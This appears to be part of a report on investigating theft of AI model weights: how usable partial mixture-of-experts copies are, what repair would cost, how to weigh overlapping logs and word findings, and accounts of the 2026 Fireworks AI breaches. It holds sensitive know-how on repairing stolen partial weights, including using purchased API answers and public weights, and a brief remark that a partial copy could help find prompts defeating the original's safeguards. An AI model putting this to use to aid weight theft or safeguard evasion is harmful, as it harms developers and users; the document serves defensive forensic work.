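A mixture-of-experts model copes better with missing experts, because its router can pick the next best ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReviveMoE* on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, to find out whether a service could keep running after a processor failed. They disabled the same experts in every layer without retraining the model. The table compares their results with those of Lasby and colleagues and those in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026). SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

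| Model | Experts removed | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 in 32, evenly spaced | GSM8K | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 in 4, evenly spaced | GSM8K | 64.1 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 in 4, those the test used most | GSM8K | 64.1 | 31.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 in 4, at random | AIME25 | 76.7 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 in 4, by measured contribution | AIME25 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
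| Kimi-K2 | 1 in 4, those used least often | SWE-Bench Verified | 55.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1 in 4, by measured contribution | SWE-Bench Verified | 55.4 | 58.0 |

The two Kimi-K2 copies were the same size, but one could fix bugs as well as the original and the other could fix none. The copy that failed was missing the least-used experts, some of which are probably essential when they are needed.

Easy tests can hide this kind of damage. After the random removal, gpt-oss-20b's score on general knowledge (MMLU) fell only from 84.0 to 74.8, and the model became better at predicting ordinary text, but its score on competition math (AIME25) fell by more than half. To learn what a partial copy can do, developers should test it on the abilities they are most worried about.

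### The few experts that matter most

Removing one expert usually makes little difference. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) found no reliable difference between removing an expert that the model had picked for a particular subject and removing another expert. But a few experts matter far more than the rest. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that removing two of the 1,664 experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its average on nine tests to 58.0, compared with 66.8 when the researchers removed two others from the same layers. That is a bigger loss than the 6 points lost when one careful method removed half of all the experts.

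The same paper found no such experts in OLMoE or Moonlight. In models that have them, they may stay the same from version to version. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified them in the base, instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and concluded that they are persistent.

In other models the important experts form a larger group. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes a model that lost 14 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K after its 70 least useful experts (27 percent of the total) were removed. Removing one of the most useful experts did about as much harm, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

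If a model's *k* essential experts are scattered at random among the shards, a copy with 78 percent of the experts has all the essential ones with probability 0.78^*k*, which is 61 percent for two essential experts and 29 percent for five. This formula does not apply to files stored by layer. The two essential experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite are both near the start of the model, so a thief who copied the shards in order would get them early.

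### Whether these results apply to a thief

Researchers who remove parts of a model usually have the whole model and choose what to remove. Lasby and colleagues chose which of Kimi-K2's experts to remove by running the full model on about 12,000 text samples and measuring what each expert contributed. When they used general web text instead of code for this, several of the reduced models could no longer write working code. A thief with an incomplete copy cannot make these measurements and has no choice about which parts are missing.

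The random and evenly spaced removals are therefore a better guide, but even they may overstate how well the incomplete copy would work. Li et al. and Kapusuzoglu et al. removed only experts and left the attention blocks, routers, embeddings and output layer intact, whereas the hypothetical copy is missing everything in its last 17 layers.

The work on layers is closer to the invented case. One of Shrestha and colleagues' two methods removed layers from the end, which requires no study of the model. However, they kept the output layer, and the invented model has more than 100 times as many parameters as any model they tested. A larger model might tolerate the loss better, but we can't tell from their results.

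An intruder who can run programs next to the full model has the same advantage as the researchers, and might leave parts out on purpose. Kimi-K2, at about 4 bits per weight, still scored 57.6 on SWE-Bench Verified after Lasby and colleagues removed half its experts. It lost other abilities, and its score on multi-step tool use fell from 35.5 to 16.4. A copy of the invented model with half its experts would take up about 250 GB at 4 bits per weight, the same as a complete 2-bit copy, and about 125 GB at 2 bits. Lasby and colleagues did not test a model with half its experts at 2 bits, so a developer should be cautious about ruling out a usable copy when the total is between 125 and 250 GB.

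### Pieces from different versions

A thief might also collect every piece of a model, but from different versions. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that regularly transforms the weights at random, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces from different versions don't work together. When the researchers combined mismatched layers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the result predicted text no better than a model with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same level.

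Brown and colleagues found with a similar defense that a whole model is much harder to recover than a single altered layer. This partly supports their assumption that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, but it doesn't test it directly, because their altered layers still contained all the original information, unlike a missing layer.

Ordinary versions of a model are much more alike than these deliberately scrambled ones. In the invented case, the developer replaced the checkpoint on day 36, and the intruder might have read the other 88 shards before then. Both versions come from the same training run, so the developer should assume that their shards would work together and treat the copy as complete.

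### Early checkpoints, add-ons and optimizer state

An early checkpoint is a complete model that a thief can run immediately, although it is less capable than the finished one. If the developer saved it after 10 trillion of 14 trillion training tokens, the thief would have to find suitable data, do the last 29 percent of the training, and repeat any later tuning to match the finished model.

An adapter may be worth as much as the whole fine-tuned model if its base is public. A common type of adapter stores two thin matrices for each matrix it changes and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 have 131,000 in total, or 0.8 percent as many. Such an adapter for a model with 70 billion parameters might take up about 1 GB, which is far too small for a traffic total to rule out its theft.

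Some developers fine-tune all the weights of a public model rather than train one from scratch. A thief with an incomplete copy of such a model could fill the gaps with the public weights, which are usually close to the fine-tuned ones. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) assumes an attacker who combines the public model with whatever weights are exposed and less than 1 percent of the original training data to get a model that performs about as well, not an exact copy. The fictional developer in this report trained its model from scratch, so no public version exists.

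Optimizer state alone is nearly useless to someone who wants to run the model, because its running averages describe recent changes to the weights, not the weights themselves. But training software often saves the 32-bit weights in the same files as the averages, so a folder labeled "optimizer" may contain the whole model. Investigators should look inside the files before they dismiss such a theft.

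### Combining a partial copy with purchased answers

If the developer sells access to its model, a thief can buy answers from the original to help repair a damaged copy. Experiments by Shrestha and colleagues suggest this could help a great deal. Their shortened Llama model kept 26 percentage points more of its multiple-choice performance when they retrained it on the full model's answers than when they used the answers in a public data set. On tasks such as writing code, the gain with another data set was 31 points.

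*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) proposes completing a partly recovered network in this way but does not try it. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes a related experiment on small image-recognition networks. The researchers kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest on labeled images. The more layers they recovered, the fewer images they needed.

A thief who is missing the output layer may also be able to recover it, since Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface. After a suspected partial theft, investigators should therefore check whether anyone has been using customer accounts to collect the model's answers in bulk, and keep checking after the intruder has lost access.

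### What a thief can learn without running the model

A few kilobytes can reveal a model's architecture. The configuration file normally gives the number of layers and experts and the dimensions of the matrices, and the header of a single shard may give some of the same information. These details could save a competitor some experiments, but it would still have to pay for the training.

Outsiders can work out some details of a model's architecture without stealing anything. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) used the public interface of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate that its embeddings had 4,096 values per token. A competitor who knows one dimension of a model has therefore not necessarily stolen a file.

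Part of a model can also help someone attack the original. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* used rebuilt networks to design images that would fool the original network, and the images worked more often when the rebuilt network contained more of the original layers. A partial language model might similarly help a thief find prompts that defeat the original's safeguards, but the experiment covered only small image networks.

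An extortionist may need only a single genuine shard to make a threat credible, because the victim may not be able to tell whether the extortionist has the rest.

### Three tiers of usefulness

A developer can sort partial copies by what a thief would have to do to use them:

| Tier | Examples | Further cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as it is | An early checkpoint, an adapter with a public base, or a model that lacks only some of its experts | Little or none, but with lower quality in some cases |
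| Repairable | A model that lacks a block of layers | Roughly 1% to 60% of the original training cost, with no assurance of full recovery |
| Informative only | A configuration file, a few shards, or the optimizer's running averages | Close to the cost of training a new model |

The range for repairs is wide because it comes from two very different experiments on small models. For a model trained on 14 trillion tokens, the 94 billion tokens in the Llama example would be 0.7 percent of the original training. Long and colleagues needed the 60 percent to repair their mismatched layers. If the original training had cost $78 million, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4, the repair would cost about $0.5 million to $47 million. The cheaper repair left a model with half the original's score in grade-school mathematics, and a much larger model might need more tokens.

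A copy that lacks part of every matrix is hard to assign to a tier. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) hid some of the weights of a small image network from an attacker, who had to guess them. Hiding one particular selection of 10 percent of the weights cut the network's accuracy from almost 80 percent to about 44 percent. With more than 20 percent hidden, the remaining weights gave the attacker almost no advantage. Until there is better evidence from language models, such a copy belongs in the lowest tier.

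The hypothetical 78 percent copy belongs in the middle tier. It cannot run without an output layer, but a thief could build on its embeddings and first 62 layers, and could buy answers from the public service to help with the repair. A well-funded thief might end up with a model that answers knowledge questions well but reasons much less reliably than the original.

The copy would move to the top tier if the intruder had obtained the other 88 shards elsewhere. The developer can't rule this out because it has no storage logs for the first 24 days. The copy would move to the lowest tier if the 0.4 TB of temporary files had been 80 unaltered shards and the intruder took nothing else, because those shards would contain at most 16 of the 80 layers.

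The developer has the whole model, so it can reduce this uncertainty with an experiment. It can remove the last 88 shards from a test copy, spend a fixed budget repairing it, and measure which abilities return. The result would apply to this particular model and these missing shards, although a thief with more money or a better method might restore more.

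## Combining the records into a finding and revising it

The developer in the invented case has a partial answer from each record and has to turn them into one statement. It starts by putting the events in order:

| Day | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee accidentally publishes an access key | Code repository |
| 1–24 | Up to 0.8 TB of unexplained data leaves over the internet | Cloud bill and recipients' records |
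| 25–60 | Another 0.4 to 0.6 TB of unexplained data leaves | Flow records |
| 38 | The intruder logs in to a machine that holds a training team credential | Login records |
| 41 | Someone uses that credential to read 312 shards (1.56 TB) | Audit trail and cloud bill |
| 41 | Free disk space on the same server falls by 0.4 TB and returns six hours later | Monitoring system |
| 60 | The developer revokes the intruder's last credentials | Account records |

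The 312 shards total 1.56 TB, so the limit of 1.5 TB for all 60 days only narrowly rules out an unaltered copy. The dates make that conclusion much stronger. Shards that someone read on day 41 could not have left before then, and the limit from that day on is 0.6 TB through the gateway plus 0.1 TB over the private link. The combined 0.7 TB is less than half the size of the shards.

The developer can also use the dates for two more checks. If the 0.4 TB of temporary files went out over the internet, most of it must have moved to another internal machine first. The developer has already checked idle servers for a matching drop in free space, and can now check busy ones. It can also split the residual by date. If less than 0.39 TB could be unexplained on days 41 to 60, a 4-bit copy of the 312 shards did not leave through the gateway in that period, though a 2-bit copy, at about 0.2 TB, still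 might have.

### Records that repeat each other

Investigators who count the same event twice will be too sure of their conclusion. Suppose they want to know whether the read on day 41 was made by the intruder or by an employee doing unscheduled work who later denied it. They start by treating the two as equally likely, then decide that each of three records is ten times as likely if the intruder was responsible: the unexplained requests in the audit trail, the extra 1.56 TB on the bill, and the drop in free space. Multiplying the three gives odds of 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9 percent.

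But the bill measured the same transfer as the audit trail. Once investigators know about the read, they should expect the extra 1.56 TB on the bill no matter who read the files, so the bill doesn't change the odds (a factor of 1). An employee might also have saved the files and cleaned up afterward, so the drop in free space might multiply the odds by 1.5. The odds are then 15 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent. The bill is still useful because it shows that the audit trail is accurate.

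The flow records and the cloud bill have a similar problem. Their totals for days 25 to 60 agree, but investigators subtract the same list of explained traffic from each total to get the residual. If that list is wrong by 0.1 TB, both residuals are wrong by the same amount, and averaging them does not reduce the error.

A good test of independence is whether a single fault or lie could make both records wrong. For example, the backup provider's list of received files is largely independent of the developer's flow records, because different companies made them. Two employees' memories of the same meeting are less independent.

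### Words for likelihood and confidence

Readers interpret words like "likely" very differently, so investigators should attach numbers to them. US intelligence agencies use a scale set by *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015):

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
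| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Britain's intelligence analysts use a similar scale with somewhat different ranges, so a developer should print whichever scale it adopts.

Under the US directive, analysts should treat confidence separately from likelihood and not combine the two in one sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects how good the evidence for that estimate is. An investigator with no logs might call a theft a roughly even chance, but only with low confidence, whereas anyone can give a coin toss the same odds of landing heads with high confidence.

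Three levels of confidence are probably enough for a weights theft. High confidence requires independent records that agree. Moderate confidence can rest on one good record, or on several that share a weakness. Confidence is low if the estimate depends mostly on judgment or on what happened during a gap in the logs.

### The finding in the invented case

The developer can now give an answer to each of the four questions. Reading and copying need more than one row, because the evidence for their parts differs:

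| Question | Finding | Likelihood | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Someone read 312 of the 400 shards on day 41 | Almost certain | High | Signs that both the audit trail and the bill are wrong |
| Read | The intruder was the reader | Very likely | Moderate | An employee's admission, or a lost job record |
| Left | The 0.4 TB of temporary files contained weights | Likely | Moderate | Another program that explains the files |
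| Left | A usable or repairable copy left the company | 30–75% | Low | A shard found outside, a relay machine, or a much smaller residual |
| Which | If a model left, it was the trillion-parameter one | Very likely | Moderate | An unexplained read of the older model |
| How complete | If a copy left, it lacked the last 88 shards | Likely | Low | Storage records for days 1–24, or signs of copying from a server's cache |

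The range of 30 to 75 percent reflects a disagreement among the invented developer's investigators. Those at the low end point out that the temporary files disappeared after six hours and that no record shows a large transfer out. Those at the high end think an intruder who had read and apparently packed most of a model would probably have found a way to send it out during the next 19 days. The investigators can't settle this from the surviving records. The developer should publish the range, because averaging it to "roughly even chance" would hide the disagreement and imply that the evidence supports that specific estimate.

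The last two rows apply only if a copy left. To estimate the chance that someone outside has a complete copy, investigators have to multiply:

chance of a complete copy outside = chance that a copy left × chance that it was complete, if it left

"Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, so the chance that a copy was complete is 20 to 45 percent. Multiplying the low figures gives 6 percent, and the high ones 34 percent. The developer could reasonably call a complete theft unlikely and still prepare for one.

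Written out for people who will not read the table, the finding might be:

> On day 41, someone using a stolen credential read 78 percent of the weights of our trillion-parameter base model, which had not had safety training. That person was very likely the intruder. We cannot determine whether a copy left the company. Our traffic records make it very unlikely that those weights left over the network at full size, but a compressed copy could have. We have no storage logs for days 1 to 24 and no records of removable drives. We are acting as though someone outside the company has a partial copy.

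### Two badly worded findings

The same evidence could produce a much more comforting statement:

> We found no evidence of theft, and our traffic records confirm that the 2 TB model never left our network.

The first half relies on readers not knowing that the storage logs cover only 36 of the 60 days. The second half is true at most of a full-size copy on the routes the developer measured. The statement also omits the read on day 41, which customers would surely want to know about. A better version is:

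> An intruder very likely read most of the model's weights. A full-size copy of the whole model did not leave by the network routes we measured, but a compressed copy could have. Our storage logs for the first 24 days are missing.

It is just as easy to overstate the theft:

> Hackers stole 1.56 TB of our most advanced AI and can now run it without safeguards.

The object store sent those 1.56 TB to a server inside the company, and no record shows that any of them left. The 312 shards also lack the output layer, so they could not run without repair. The developer could instead write:

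> An intruder very likely read 78 percent of the model's weights. We do not know whether they got a copy out. If they did, they would have to rebuild the other 22 percent before the model could run, unless they obtained that part during the period without logs.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

In the fall of 2026, Fireworks AI, which helps companies run and develop AI models, had to widen a published finding within about a month. It discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company published its first notice on October 9, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

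*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes that notice. The intruder had accessed the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, including API keys and tokens that customers had stored there. At the time, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

On October 23, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach the company's development machines and run an unauthorized workload. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to 杨, and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the second breach involved tens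 of thousands of files, some with customer data.

Fireworks published a wider finding on November 9, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks. It now reported effects on customers' account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Accounts of the update disagree about what happened to the models:

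| Account | Intrusion that affected the models | Description of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | Early October | The breach "impacted" them |
| David | Apparently early October | The attacker "reached" them |
| Greig | Unclear | Criminals "stole" AI-specific data |
| 杨 | Not specified | Both unlawful access and a leak |

The early October breach is the better supported answer because Bloomberg explicitly links it to the models. If that is right, Fireworks found no evidence in October that the intruder had accessed models, then found evidence a month later that the same intrusion had reached them. The company's first statement may have been accurate at the time, but a customer who treated it as final would have been wrong.

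None of the four accounts establishes whether the intruder only read the weights or also removed them. "Impacted" could mean either. The words "stole" in one article and "leak" in another do not count as two pieces of evidence for removal, because both articles rely on the same update from Fireworks.

"Incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean copies with missing files, or complete copies of models still in training. 杨 translates it as "unfinished", which suggests the second meaning. An affected customer should therefore ask Fireworks which files the intruder read, how many bytes of each, and whether any record shows the files leaving its systems.

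### What makes the scope grow

Exposed credentials can quickly widen an investigation, because each one an intruder reads may open another system. The coding company Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, according to David. The bucket held records of coding agents' work, some of which still contained credentials. Cursor says those credentials led to a tampered software extension, which its marketplace cache served for about 11 hours on October 29. An investigator who looked only at the accounts first misused at Fireworks would not have found that extension.

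Uber's data became part of the incident in a similar way. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's license data on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse. Uber's alerts never went off. An investigation that only covered the period up to the day of discovery would have missed this access.

David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind the incidents at Uber, Cursor and a third customer, the software company Notion. Investigators should keep such incidents on one timeline but not treat them as one intrusion until a shared credential, machine or file connects them.

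Scope also grows when outside records arrive late. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a dated account of this:

| Date | What Notion learned or did |
|---|---|
| November 2 | Fireworks reported access to a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data |
| November 3 | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| November 4 | Notion deleted all its data in the Fireworks system |
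| November 6 | Fireworks reported possible access to customer data |
| November 8 | Fireworks confirmed the "final impacted dataset" |
| November 9 | Notion contacted affected customers |

When Notion analyzed the dataset it received on November 8, it found customers' AI chat transcripts. An announcement on November 3 that no customer data was involved would have been contradicted within a week. Notion deleted its data two days before it learned that customers might be affected. The deletion stopped further access, but it could have made the later analysis impossible if Fireworks had been unable to supply the affected dataset.

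Outside records can also fill in details. In its first account of the July intrusion, Hugging Face mentioned a package server without specifying which one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a later update, identified the server as Artifactory and disclosed that the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in it.

In the invented case, the developer is waiting for two suppliers to say how much data they received. Suppose the software supplier confirms receiving the 0.1 TB that looked like routine reports. The residual then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 TB, and its upper limit from 0.6 to 0.5 TB. The developer should update these figures in its finding, but not the likelihood that a copy left, because a 4-bit copy of the 312 shards still fits.

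### Publishing before the investigation ends

A developer often has to make a statement before it has these answers. Hugging Face handled this well in its July 16 notice by making clear which statements might change. It reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, said it was still assessing whether the intrusion affected partner or customer data, and stated separately that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

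Each later version of the finding should give its date, what changed and which new evidence prompted the change. The developer should also keep the old versions available, as Notion did when it corrected its timeline on November 12 and linked to the previous article.

These statements may later matter in court. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action that a former Uber driver filed against Fireworks on November 17. The complaint, which contains only allegations, begins its timeline with Fireworks's own report of the misuse on October 6. A developer can more easily defend an early statement that turned out to be incomplete if it can show what it knew on each date.

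### When an investigation can stop

Investigators can always request another log, so they need criteria for when to stop. A full search using every account, machine and copy on their list should turn up nothing new to add. They should have completed a search for every route and day, or stated why no search is possible. And no record they are still waiting for should be able to change a decision.

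In the invented case, the suppliers' replies fail that last test. Even if both confirm every byte, the residual will be 0.4 TB, just enough for a 4-bit copy of the 312 shards and more than enough for a smaller one. The developer would still have to act as though a partial copy were outside, so it has no reason to delay warnings until the suppliers reply. It should, however, finish searching for a relay machine before it closes the case, because finding one that received 0.4 TB on day 41 and later sent it to an unknown address would make a theft very likely.

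The developer should also consider how much work each inquiry would take. If the suppliers can reply in an hour, the developer may as well ask. Rebuilding a month of deleted records from hundreds of disks is worthwhile only if the result could change what the developer does.

An investigation can end without determining whether a theft happened. If it does, the last version of the finding should list the events that would reopen the investigation, such as a ransom demand that includes a genuine shard, a suspect model appearing on a public platform, or a provider finding an old log. The developer also has to keep the disk images, log exports and checkpoint hashes, because without them it might not be able to test a suspect model that appears a year later.
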